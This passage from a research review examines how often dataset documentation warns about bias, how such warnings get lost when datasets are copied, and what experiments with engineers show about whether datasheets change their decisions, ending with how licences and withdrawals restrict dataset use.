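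This method counts a single vague sentence as a completed section and misses warnings placed under unexpected headings, so the true share of cards with a warning could be higher or lower than 8%. When the team applied a similar method to dataset pages on GitHub, which has no standard card, the figure for considerations was 2%.

Popular datasets had much fuller cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had text in all five sections, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Only 82 datasets accounted for 80% of downloads. Most datasets therefore had no warning, but most downloads probably came from datasets whose cards had at least some text where a warning would go.

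In the 100 most popular dataset cards, the considerations section, which covers social impact, biases and limitations, took up only 2.1% of the text, compared with 36.2% for description and 33.6% for structure. Yang and colleagues suggest that this section is harder to write than the others, and cite a Hugging Face user study in which people found limitations the most difficult part.

They also asked five doctoral students to grade 150 cards from zero to five. The cards averaged 2.92 for describing the dataset but only 1.14 for guidance on using it, close to the grade for "minimal, vague content". This is useful evidence because the students judged the content, not just whether a heading had text under it.

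Users may not read a completed section of a dataset card. Datasets with cards received 95.0% of all downloads, but people can download a dataset with a line of code and never open its card. The link between documentation and popularity is also hard to interpret, because good documentation may attract users, or makers may document a dataset properly because it is popular.

### Usage sections and the download estimate

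Yang and colleagues tried to estimate one effect of documentation on popularity. Some card writers add a usage section, with instructions for downloading and loading the data, although the suggested card doesn't include one. Yang and colleagues report in the main text that 33.2% of cards have this section, but their experiment used 567 cards, or 7.6%, and they don't explain the difference.

The team first ranked each dataset by downloads against others created in the same month, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. They trained the language model BERT to predict this rank from the words on the card. They then deleted the usage section from each of the 567 cards and had the model predict the ranks again. The average prediction changed as follows:

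0.3917 − 0.3732 = 0.0185

This is a fall of 1.85 points on a 100-point ranking scale, so Yang and colleagues' description of it as a 1.85% decrease in downloads is misleading. In a month with 1,000 new datasets, a dataset would drop about 18 places, and the difference in downloads would depend on its starting rank.

The experiment does not show that usage sections cause downloads. No user saw the edited cards, so the result describes only the model's predictions. The model had learned which words tend to appear on the cards of popular datasets. A well-funded team might write clear instructions and also advertise its dataset, in which case the instructions would predict downloads without causing them. Deleting a section also shortened the card, and popular datasets tend to have longer cards, so length may partly explain the change in the model's predictions. Only 52 uploaders produced all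 567 cards, so a few prolific ones could have shaped the result.

Yang and colleagues propose a randomised trial as the next step. Researchers could add a usage section to a random half of a set of cards and compare downloads between the two halves. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about warnings, because instructions make a dataset easier to use, whereas a good warning might work by discouraging some people from downloading it.

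### Download pages compared with papers

Hugging Face at least prompts card writers to discuss bias. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, which first appeared in 2023, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) checked by hand the documentation of 100 popular datasets, 25 each from Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository. They looked only at the page where people download the data.

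Of the pages, 95% described earlier uses and 62% recommended uses, but only 2% listed uses to avoid. Three pages, all on Hugging Face, mentioned bias or potentially harmful content. By the definition above, at most two of these 100 popular datasets could have had a usable warning on the download page. Only 38 of the datasets were about people, so some of the others may have had no social bias to report, but at least 36 of those 38 had no usable warning on the page.

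None of the 100 pages had a list of errors found after release, where an audit's findings would belong. Rondina and colleagues also noticed that information was common where a platform's form had a field for it and rare where the form had none. For instance, every page on OpenML and UC Irvine gave a licence, but fewer than half of those on Hugging Face did.

Dataset papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, discuss weaknesses in the data much more often than papers in journals that specialise in describing scientific datasets. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) covers 232 papers from the conference's datasets track, published between 2021 and 2023. Of these, 65.08% discussed limits on generalising from the data and 58.36% discussed social concerns. In the journals, the figures were 8.14% and 12.35%. NeurIPS encourages authors to use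 datasheets and similar forms, which may explain part of the difference. The journals also publish data that wasn't made for machine learning, so the two groups of papers were written for different readers.

The newest figures come from *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), which examined 602 papers, mostly about heavily downloaded Hugging Face datasets, for 30 kinds of information. A language model extracted the information from every paper, and people then checked its work on 102 of them. This process found known biases reported in 74% of the checked papers and 49% of the 500 unchecked ones. The researchers chose the 102 papers by hand and the 500 automatically, so the gap may reflect the choice of papers as well as the model's mistakes.

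Limitations were far more common, appearing in 95% of the checked papers and 90% of the others. An author can describe a dataset as small or its labels as noisy without mentioning any group of people, so a limitations section is poor evidence that a paper warns about bias. Only 43% of the checked papers and 30% of the others reported the annotators' demographics, which might help readers suspect label bias.

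| Study | Documents | What the researchers looked for | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 7,433 Hugging Face cards | Any text under considerations | 8% |
| Rondina and colleagues | 100 download pages on four platforms | Bias or harmful content | 3% |
| *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* | 232 NeurIPS dataset papers | Social concerns | 58% |
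| Arda and colleagues | 102 papers, checked by people | Known biases | 74% |
| Arda and colleagues | 500 papers, labelled by a model | Known biases | 49% |

These studies used different datasets, years and definitions, so subtracting one figure from another would not show how many warnings appear in a paper but not on the download page. Still, the gap between the figures is so wide that many dataset makers have probably described a bias in their paper and left it off the download page. Copying the paragraph from the paper to the page would fix this. A direct test would compare the paper and the download page for the same datasets.

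There are few signs that data cards have improved since 2023. *AdaQE-CG* (2026), a paper on generating documentation with AI, describes a collection of data cards with plenty of technical detail, but in which limitations, recommendations and ethical matters remain under-represented. Model cards, the equivalent documents for trained models, have a similar weakness. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that about 60% of a sample of 100 model cards from Hugging Face covered bias and fairness, but often superficially.

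### Judging quality as well as presence

Checking whether documentation mentions a topic is quick, but it doesn't distinguish a vague warning from a usable one. In *The State of Data Curation at NeurIPS*, Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) went further by assessing 60 datasets from the NeurIPS track against a rubric. The rubric draws on data curation (looking after data), a practice that grew out of librarianship and archives. Its criteria include whether the data suit their purpose, whom they represent, and whether the makers considered ethics and their own point of view.

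*Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* (2024) describes two difficulties in an earlier trial of the approach on 25 datasets. Assessors needed expertise in data curation, and it was unclear how much documentation a dataset's makers should be responsible for. How that responsibility is defined affects every completion rate. For example, a warning without error rates may still count as complete if makers have no duty to test a model on each group.

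The quality of documentation also depends on whether users can compare it across datasets. For *Right the Docs* (2023), Reid and Williams studied nine voice datasets, including Mozilla's Common Voice, and interviewed 13 people who worked with voice or similar data. Speech software often works worse for some accents, ages and genders, so developers need to know who is speaking in the recordings. One interviewee described having to search deep into a collection for this information and sometimes not finding it.

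Reid and Williams concluded that the documentation was "inchoate, inadequate and incommensurate". "Incommensurate" means that the descriptions could not be compared on a common measure. For example, if one dataset's makers report that 30% of speakers are women, and another's report that women account for 200 hours of recordings, a developer cannot tell which dataset has the better balance. The researchers picked the nine datasets for their variety, so the findings illustrate the problem but do not establish how common it is.

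### What disappears from copies

A good warning on the original page does not help someone who gets the data elsewhere. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) investigated this problem for medical images, where losing a few columns can hide a bias completely. It examined where people could obtain 30 of the most cited datasets, ten each of medical images, ordinary images and text, and how well the hosting platforms documented them.

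Their most striking case was ISIC, an archive of skin photographs that researchers use to train software to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. In May 2024 the team found 27 datasets related to ISIC on Hugging Face and 640 on Kaggle. The original ISIC datasets took up 38 gigabytes, and the Kaggle versions took up 2.35 terabytes, about 62 times as much. Some uploaders had cropped the pictures or added labels, so not all the versions were plain duplicates. Several versions with around 13,000 downloads had no licence or no mention of the original source.

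Other medical datasets had spread in the same way. Kaggle had 350 datasets related to BraTS, a collection of brain scans, and 24 related to INBreast, a collection of mammograms. One INBreast uploader explained, "I'm just uploading here this data as a backup". A dataset titled "ACDC lung" contained pictures of hearts, apparently because two unrelated collections share the abbreviation ACDC. On Hugging Face, the team found a copy of MIMIC-CXR, a large set of chest X-rays, with no documentation.

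A copied dataset can lose both a warning and the data behind it. Medical datasets often come with each patient's age and sex, but people who repost them for machine learning often keep only the images and the diagnoses. For example, the original page for a set of mole photographs might include a warning that few of the patients were under 40. If someone reposts the photographs without that page or the age column, the next user has no warning and cannot rediscover the problem by counting, because a picture of a mole does not reveal the patient's age. Testing the finished model on younger patients would require data from another source.

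If a dataset lacks patient identifiers, pictures of the same person can end up in both the training and test data, and a model can then score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found clear patient identifiers in six of the ten original medical datasets. To check whether a copy still had them, a user would often have to download the whole dataset and search its files.

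Kaggle gives each dataset a usability score, which affects its position in search results and whether it is tagged "well-documented". Researchers found problems even in datasets with a perfect score. An uploader could describe the source as "uses internet sources", or set the update frequency to "never", and still score highly. PhysioNet, a platform for medical data, handles this better because its editors check each submission and can send it back if information is missing.

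The study is strong evidence that undocumented copies exist and that people download them. It doesn't give the share of copies that lost a warning, because the team did not compare each copy with its original line by line. Some originals also have little documentation. *VIDS* (2026) proposes a standard for medical image datasets and uses it to score four well-known ones, including BraTS, on how well they recorded the origins of their labels. The average was 0.4 out of 5, although scoring datasets against the paper's own standard was likely to expose gaps.

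Users may at least be able to trace a copied dataset to its source. *Dataset Collections* (2026) introduces a tool that computes a perceptual hash for each medical image, a short code that stays similar after small changes to the image. Users compute the codes on their own computers and compare them with those of public datasets, without sharing the images. Someone with an unlabelled folder of scans could use a match to find the original documentation and any warning in it, if the original dataset is in the tool's database.

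### Scoring and extracting documentation automatically

Reading documents by hand is too slow for platforms that host hundreds of thousands of datasets, so researchers have begun to use language models instead. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025), in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, argue that datasheets describe a dataset without measuring its quality. They also say, without offering evidence, that users seldom consult datasheets. Their alternative, DataRubrics, has ten dimensions, including the source of the data, the annotators, the quality checks and the languages covered. A person or a language model assigns labels on each dimension and must point to the passage in the dataset's paper that supports them.

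None of the ten dimensions in DataRubrics covers bias or uses to avoid. A paper could do well on all of them and contain no warning, so DataRubrics would need another dimension to measure how often documentation contains a usable one.

In the project, experts labelled 100 NeurIPS papers and a second expert checked each one. The team later compared 100 of these labels with the output of GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, and judged that 26% of the experts' labels were still wrong. Many of the errors involved mistaking labels written by people for labels produced by a model, and the automatic scoring made similar mistakes. Completion rates in this field may therefore be off by several percentage points, whether people or models read the papers.

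Arda and colleagues tested whether software could copy information from papers into Croissant, a standard machine-readable format for dataset descriptions. This could help narrow the gap between papers and download pages, because maintainers could start from a draft instead of a blank form. The best of the 24 systems, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper at once, scored 0.709 on a scale from 0 to 1. Systems that used the same model but split the work into several steps did worse. They left 10.9% to 14.8% of the documented answers blank in the fields on responsible use, which include biases, compared with 2.4% for the single reading.

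These scores depend partly on how the team made the answer key. People corrected a draft by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a model tends to agree with a key based on its own draft. When the team rebuilt the key for ten papers from a draft by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, that model's score rose from 0.673 to 0.930. The other systems' ranking changed little, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than any single score. Developers have since released stronger models, which may well do better.

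More basically, software cannot extract a warning that nobody wrote. In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on writing complete documentation from papers and found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source. A model that fills in more fields is more likely to include something the paper does not support. An invented answer about bias could be worse than a blank field, because a user who reads that the sample is balanced has less reason to check than one who finds nothing under "biases".

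## Experiments and interviews with people who use dataset documentation

When a warning stays with the data, its effect depends on whether users read it, understand it and act on it. Researchers have studied this by watching people work with datasets and interviewing them about their jobs. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which some engineers received a datasheet with a biased collection of photographs and others received only the photographs.

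### A datasheet for biased photographs

Boyd's 2020 doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, describes this experiment, which took place in July 2020 with 23 machine-learning engineers. Their experience ranged from about a month to 15 years, and eight were students. Each engineer worked for about 25 minutes on their own computer and thought aloud while Boyd recorded their voice and screen.

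The engineers had to plan software for a national chain of jewellery shops, which wanted it first to detect faces in its shops and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. They had to decide whether and how to use a large collection of photographs, and saw 171 of them, presented as a random sample. Boyd had deliberately over-represented white men in this sample. About 71% of its pictures appeared to show men and 89% appeared to show white people. A system trained on such pictures could make more mistakes on dark-skinned women, and so wrongly accuse more of them. The photographs also raised a question of consent, because the people in them had not agreed to this use.

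Boyd randomly chose 11 engineers to receive a datasheet, and the other 12 worked without one. The datasheet answered the questions of Gebru and colleagues, with some invented details. Its section on uses included the warning "Caution should be taken when using this dataset on its own" and advised adding examples of minority groups and checking the model's accuracy for dark skin tones, older adults and women. The warning and advice are more useful than many real warnings because they name the groups and suggest a remedy, but they give no percentages. Another answer was misleading because it described a visual check of the sample for "basic demographic representativeness".

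Ten of the 11 engineers read at least part of the datasheet. This surprised Boyd, who had planned to rebalance the groups if too few people opened it. Three engineers commented on its length and closed it, but returned to it when they had questions about the data. After the task, Boyd interviewed everyone. She started with neutral questions about their plans and later asked directly whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

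| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| During the task, without prompting | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the ethics question | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the ethics question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

Without prompting, 64% of the engineers with a datasheet raised an issue, compared with 33% of those without one. The difference looks large, but the groups were very small. Boyd gives the counts without a significance test, so the calculations here are new. Fisher's exact test starts by assuming that the datasheet had no effect and that the same 11 engineers would have spoken up in either group. The probability that random assignment would put exactly seven of them in the datasheet group is:

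C(11,7) × C(12,4) / C(23,11) = 330 × 495 / 1,352,078 ≈ 0.12

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Adding the probabilities of all other splits that are at least as unlikely gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.22. If datasheets had no effect, an experiment of this size would produce a result at least this uneven more than one time in five. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of having no datasheet to 59 points in favour of having one.

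The groups were much closer on biased training data, the fault Boyd had planted in the photographs. Five of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised it unprompted, as did four of the 12 without one (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.68). These counts come from a table that also includes remarks made in the interviews. Its entries for biased data add up to 17 engineers, ten with a datasheet and seven without, but the total in the text is 15. At least one of the figures must be wrong, though a small correction would still leave the evidence for a difference weak.

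One possible explanation is that engineers could see the imbalance in the photographs but not whether anyone had consented. Two of them first raised an ethical issue while reading the datasheet's answer about confidentiality, which acknowledged that people might not have given permission. Two others first thought of bias while reading how the makers had selected the pictures. None of the four was reading the explicit warning at the time. This supports Bender and Friedman's view that plain facts about a dataset can prompt useful suspicion. Even the misleading phrase about representativeness reminded one engineer that image software often has trouble with skin tones.

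Looking at the photographs did not always reveal that they were unevenly distributed. One engineer without a datasheet, who had already mentioned a well-known project on bias in face recognition, opened the photographs and wrongly judged them "almost uniformly distributed". A percentage would have corrected this mistake, but the datasheet did not include one.

The recordings also show that a datasheet can change someone's mind. One engineer dismissed much of it as irrelevant to the task, then read that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it, and said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." Another was reassured at first because the existence of a datasheet suggested that somebody had already discussed the concerns. That engineer still went on to question the document closely, but a less careful reader might not have.

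### What the engineers proposed to do

During the interviews, Boyd told the engineers that the collection had many more men than women and lacked some skin tones, or confirmed this if they had already noticed. Most of their proposals for dealing with the imbalance were therefore responses to Boyd's spoken warning, and are little evidence of the written warning's effect.

Most engineers wanted to change the mix of people in the photographs, but they disagreed about the goal. Four wanted the mix to match the shops' locations or customers, while four others wanted equal numbers from each group. Two wanted whatever mix would make the system similarly accurate for everyone. Eight suggested collecting more data, and five suggested using the existing pictures of minority groups more often in training. Two considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people, but one gave up the idea because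 facial features differ too. The datasheet favoured making the system as accurate for minority groups as for everyone else, and said this might require oversampling those groups. Both engineers who wanted similar accuracy had received the datasheet, but others who received it preferred a different goal.

Four of the 11 engineers who received the datasheet considered replacing the dataset, compared with none of the 12 who did not (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.04). This is the experiment's best sign that a datasheet can affect a decision, but the engineers made more than a dozen kinds of proposal, and with so many comparisons one could easily differ this much by chance. One engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the project, which would have been a stronger response than replacing the dataset.

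Several features of the experiment could have affected the results. Boyd read the transcripts while watching the screen recordings, and so knew who had a datasheet when deciding whether a remark counted. Some engineers may have noticed a problem without mentioning it. The protests that followed the killing of George Floyd were also under way during the sessions, and may have made engineers in both groups more alert to bias.

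The high readership is particularly unlikely to carry over to ordinary work, because the engineers had 25 minutes and a handful of files, and a researcher was listening to them. Ten out of 11 is better treated as an upper limit on the share of people who would read a datasheet.

### From awareness to decisions

Other experiments have measured how people judge a system, how they build a model and what they download. None tested a datasheet on engineers about to train a model on the data, but they help show what a warning might achieve.

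In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) turned the questions in datasheets into short explanations for people who use or are affected by AI systems. Their 27 participants, who ranged from beginners to people with machine-learning experience, read about four imaginary systems. The systems for making bail decisions and recognising facial expressions had small, unbalanced training datasets with known problems, while those for assessing university applications and identifying speakers had fairly balanced data.

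Participants trusted the systems with faulty data less, giving them a median score of 26.5, compared with 31 for the other systems, on a scale from 6 to 42. They also rated them as less fair, with a median of 17.5 compared with 22.5, on a scale from 4 to 28. Both differences were statistically significant, and ratings did not vary significantly with expertise. Two-thirds of the participants named the demographic breakdown as the most influential part of the explanation, which suggests that even beginners can use such figures.

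The experiment cannot show how much of the distrust came from the data, because the faulty datasets always belonged to the bail and facial-expression systems, which people may distrust for other reasons. Anik and Bunt also had no group that saw the systems without explanations. Five participants said that the mere presence of an explanation increased their trust, so a company might gain trust by publishing one even if its data were poor.

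In *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed 12 data scientists, all with at least five years' experience, as they built models. Each built one model without help and another on a later day with help. For the second model, six read a short text about unfair treatment, such as banks discriminating against women who apply for loans. The other six used Aequitas, a software toolkit that measures a model's errors for different groups.

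None of the 12 participants checked their first model for bias. In the second session, four of the six who read the text checked, as did all six who used the toolkit. Dong and colleagues compared the models' false discovery rates, meaning the share of positive predictions that were wrong. They divided the rate for the disadvantaged group by the rate for everyone else, so a ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. The average ratio fell from 2.05 to 1.65 among those who read the text, a change that chance could explain. It fell from 2.45 to 1.18 among those who used the toolkit, which was statistically significant. The toolkit's users also reported more mental effort.

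These results suggest that a tool for measuring bias helps more than a reminder to care about it. However, each group had only six people, and everyone built the unaided model first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The datasets were German Credit and Adult, both of which auditors had criticised years earlier. The text for the loan task was about women, but German Credit does not reliably identify them. If the researchers compared men and women on that task, the scores are less reliable than they appear.

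The largest experiment found that a reminder had little effect on bias. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, recruited about 400 machine-learning engineers, most of them from a university bootcamp. Each wrote a program to predict people's mathematics scores from details in a job application. The researchers then compared 8.2 million predictions with the scores people had actually achieved. They randomly divided the engineers into four groups:

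- One group received training data with a realistic sampling bias.
- Another received data without that bias.
- A third received the biased data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased.
- The fourth received the biased data, the reminder and a simple guide to correcting the sample.

Most of the bias in the predictions came from the biased training data. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their variance, or scatter, rather than their bias. Suppose a woman's true score is 260, and two engineers' programs predict 220 and 260. The average prediction is 20 points too low. After a reminder, the engineers work more carefully and their programs predict 235 and 245. The average squared error falls from 800 to 425, but the average prediction is still 20 points too low. If the same thing happens for most women, the programs have become more accurate without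 becoming fairer.

Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs did worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. This is strong evidence that awareness does not necessarily lead to less biased models. It is weaker evidence about dataset warnings, because the reminder was general and a warning that names the missing group might be easier to act on.

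Engineers who received better data also spent more hours on their programs and responded more to financial incentives. This extra effort accounted for a third of the benefit of better data. Replacing or repairing a biased dataset may therefore increase engineers' effort in a way that warning them about it does not.

### Downloads after someone adds documentation

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, tested documentation on a real platform, though for models rather than datasets. In November 2022, one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The cards averaged almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with downloads of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

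They used a method called difference in differences:

effect = change in downloads for models with new cards − change for the other models

Subtracting the change in downloads for models that did not receive cards removes any rise or fall that affected all the models equally. The team added the cards in two batches a week apart. In the first batch of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the other models, so the cards had no visible effect. In the second batch of 16, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the other models showed no significant change.

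Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because the holiday fell within the three weeks after both batches. With so few models, a sudden rise in the popularity of one or two could also explain the second result.

As with usage sections on dataset cards, even a reliable increase in downloads would not show that people heeded warnings. A good warning might turn some users away, or leave downloads unchanged while leading people to test the model more carefully.

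### Why documentation goes unfinished

Interviews give a better idea of how documentation works in ordinary jobs, particularly for the people who have to write it. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company, including data scientists, software engineers and project managers. They described their current habits, answered the full list of datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently used, and then discussed the experience in a second interview.

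They found documentation useful for finding datasets and introducing colleagues to them, but had no consistent way of producing it. They thought more about whether the company had approved a dataset for a particular purpose than about whether using it was a good idea or what might go wrong. They also did not connect the datasheet questions with responsible AI (the industry's term for developing AI with attention to matters such as fairness, safety and privacy), even though some of the questions are directly about demographic groups, consent and confidential information.

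The practitioners left gaps for several reasons. They did not know how much detail to give, and usually did not ask for help when they could not answer a question. They often struggled to judge what someone unfamiliar with the dataset would need to know. Some worked with data that arrived continuously and were unsure what counted as a single dataset. These difficulties fit what Rondina and colleagues found on download pages, where information about how to use a dataset was the most common and information about how it was created and maintained was scarce.

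Lack of motivation also matters. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites research showing that documentation often lacks a clear purpose or any organisational incentive, which agrees with Winecoff and Bogen's review. Some people may see a reason to leave warnings out. In a preliminary study by Anik and Bunt, a machine-learning expert suggested that explanations for the public should perhaps omit the section on problems, because people would complain about the dataset whether or not the system was fair.

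The practitioners whom Heger and colleagues interviewed wanted software to complete as much of the documentation as possible. Gebru and colleagues had avoided automation because they wanted people to think as they answered the questions. A reasonable compromise would be to let software count the examples and copy the licence, while a person answers the questions about possible harm. Heger and colleagues recommend more explicit prompts for reflection and clearer guidance on how features of a dataset can cause harm.

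These findings come from one company, and the researchers gave participants all the questions at once in a Word document, without advice on when to answer them. Heger and colleagues therefore caution against treating their research as an evaluation of datasheets. A team that answered a few questions at each stage of building a dataset might find the work easier and think more about the answers.

Some of the missing information is known by people who never see the documentation form. Milagros Miceli and colleagues have studied data workers, who collect and label data, often for clients of an outsourcing company. For *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), they worked with data workers in Argentina and Bulgaria and argued that documentation should be designed around those workers' needs. Heger and colleagues summarise earlier research in which Miceli's group called for documentation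 to expose the unequal power between the clients who order datasets and the people who label them. A worker who has to label every face as one of four races may know that many faces fit none of the categories. If nobody records this, the client, who sees only the finished labels, cannot warn the dataset's users.

### Who reads it

The interviews contain less evidence about readers. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives on Training Data Attribution Explanations*, based on interviews with ten practitioners, reports that model developers rely mainly on their own experience to select and prepare data. Developers who trust their own judgement may see little reason to open a datasheet, especially for a dataset they have used before.

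People also read more carefully when they think the stakes are high. In Anik and Bunt's main study, 11 of 27 participants said that a system's importance would affect how closely they read, and 22 considered explanations unnecessary for uses such as advertising and video recommendations. This is a problem for general-purpose datasets because someone who downloads photographs for a small experiment may ignore the warning, and a colleague may later use the resulting model for something much more serious.

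Readers who understand a warning may still be unable to act on it. Several engineers in Boyd's experiment said they would consult the company's lawyers, and several wanted an independent body to advise on ethics. One explained, "It's important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job." The experiment had no employer or deadline, so it could not measure how often such worries keep people quiet.

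### Where the experiments and interviews disagree

The engineers who read Boyd's datasheet used it to think about privacy and bias, while the practitioners who answered similar questions for Heger and colleagues did not see the connection with responsible AI. This is most likely because their tasks differed. Boyd's engineers were looking for problems in someone else's data, and the datasheet already contained frank answers. The practitioners were describing their own data and had to think of the problems themselves. The subject may also have mattered, because face recognition in a shop raises more obvious ethical questions than many business datasets do.

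If this explanation is right, a datasheet written by an outside auditor could warn users better than one written by the maintainer, even if both answer the same questions. Researchers could test this by asking auditors and maintainers to document the same faulty datasets separately, then giving each version to a different group of engineers.

The evidence from the experiments and interviews is more consistent on the value of prompts. By the end of Boyd's interviews, 22 of the 23 engineers had named at least one ethical issue. Most evidently knew enough to recognise a problem, but many did not mention one until asked. The experienced data scientists in the study by Dong and colleagues likewise did not check for bias until they received a text or a tool. A simple question at the right moment may therefore help people notice a fault, though the results from Cowgill and colleagues suggest that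 they will often need more than a reminder to correct it.

### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would test the models that engineers deliver, since what engineers say while working is weaker evidence. Researchers could hire freelance engineers to build speech recognisers from a dataset in which women speak in only 12% of the recordings. A second dataset with more women's voices would also be available, but would take extra work to prepare. The engineers would work to a normal deadline and learn only afterwards that the trial was about bias. Some would get no warning about the data, but this would not harm the public because the researchers would never release the models.

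Each engineer would randomly receive one of four download pages:

- The first has an ordinary description with no warning.
- The second adds neutral details, making it as long as the page with a warning.
- The third adds a specific warning that gives women's share of the recordings, the difference in error rates and a use to avoid.
- The fourth has the same warning, repeats it when the data load, and supplies a short program that measures errors for women and men.

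Comparing the second and third pages would show whether the warning itself matters, rather than just the length of the documentation. Comparing the third and fourth would show whether making the warning harder to miss and easier to act on helps.

The main outcome would be the share of engineers whose models keep the gap between women's and men's error rates below a limit fixed in advance. The researchers would measure this on recordings the engineers had never seen, without knowing which page each engineer had received. They would also record who opened the page, who switched datasets and who tested their models on women and men separately, to find out at which step the warning failed. Engineers who never opened the page would stay in the analysis, because going unread is one of the ways a warning can fail.

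The trial would need far more people than Boyd's experiment. A standard formula gives the approximate number required in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected shares of success without and with the warning. Detecting a difference as large as Boyd's main result, from 33% to 64%, would take about 39 people per group. Detecting the smaller difference in unprompted remarks about biased data, from 33% to 45%, would take about 250 per group. If a warning raised the share of acceptable models from 10% to 20%, the trial would need about 200 engineers per group to detect the increase, or 800 for all four pages.

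Recruiting whole teams of engineers would make the trial more realistic, but it would require more participants. Colleagues share information, so the researchers would have to give everyone in a team the same page. Teammates' results also tend to be similar, so five members of one team would provide less evidence than five independent people. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the team's size and r measures how similar its members' results are. With teams of five and an r of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8, so each group would need about 360 engineers instead of 200.

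The researchers should also include a dataset with a trivial imbalance and warn some engineers about it. If those engineers abandon the dataset even though it is suitable, the warning has a drawback that a trial with only faulty datasets would not reveal.

A hosting platform could run a second trial with its ordinary users. It could choose datasets with confirmed faults, add specific warnings to a random half of them, and add warnings to the other half a few months later. This would show whether a warning changes downloads. Tracking what people then did with the data would be much harder, because so few models on Hugging Face declare the datasets used to train them.

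## What happened to use after restrictions and withdrawals

A warning can only affect people who read it, whereas restrictions and withdrawals are meant to affect everyone, by removing either permission to use the data or the data themselves. The best records of what happened afterwards concern two collections of images of people, which their makers withdrew over privacy and consent. These cases show how copies and derivatives survive a withdrawal, which probably depends little on what was wrong with the data, but they can't show how users respond to a finding of bias.

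### How restrictions work

Most restrictions are legal terms. As *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* explains, copyright law forbids copying or changing a work without the owner's permission, and contract law lets the owner grant permission on conditions set out in a licence. Dataset makers who gather pictures from the web often don't own them, so one dataset can have two sets of terms. The terms of ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes, allow commercial use of its labels but not of its pictures.

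The most familiar condition is a ban on commercial use. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) compare several examples in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*. DukeMTMC, the campus surveillance footage, had a standard Creative Commons licence that let anyone share or adapt the data for non-commercial purposes if they credited the makers and put any derivatives under the same licence. Microsoft's terms for its face collection MS-Celeb-1M were stricter, allowing only non-commercial research and forbidding distribution of the data or any derivatives.

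A ban on commercial use of a dataset may not apply to a police force that uses face recognition, because the force isn't selling anything. It is also unclear whether such a ban covers models trained on the data or only the data themselves.

An evaluation-only term lets people test a model on a dataset but not train one on it. This keeps prejudiced labels out of new models, but if the dataset is unbalanced, a company can still publish a flattering score from testing on it. Some licences forbid named uses, such as surveillance, but the dataset's makers have to think of the harmful uses in advance. The Montreal Data License, which a group of researchers proposed in 2019, addresses a gap in non-commercial terms by letting dataset makers specify restrictions on models trained on their data.

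Maintainers can also control who gets the files. The lightest control is a page where users agree to the terms before downloading. A stricter one is for the maintainer to decide on each request, as the organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge did for a prediction contest based on records of American families. Case-by-case access takes more work, and an approved user can still pass on a copy. But unlike an open download page, it gives the maintainer a list of users to contact if an auditor later finds a fault.

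Many datasets have no clear terms. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* covers 42 image datasets used by popular projects on GitHub. The researchers could not find a licence for 14 of them, and 11 were still unclear after they emailed dataset makers. They also examined 70 projects that stated both their own licence and their datasets. Every project's licence allowed commercial use, but 31 projects used data that did not, and for another 29 it was unclear whether the data allowed it. The 31 were not necessarily breaking any rules, because a project's licence may cover only its code, but someone who read only that licence could easily conclude that they were allowed to sell a product based on the project.

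### Two withdrawn datasets in later papers

Microsoft and the Duke researchers took down their datasets in April 2019, after the artist Adam Harvey and the programmer Jules LaPlace investigated them. The investigation drew attention to the lack of consent and to companies linked to mass surveillance that were using both datasets in research.

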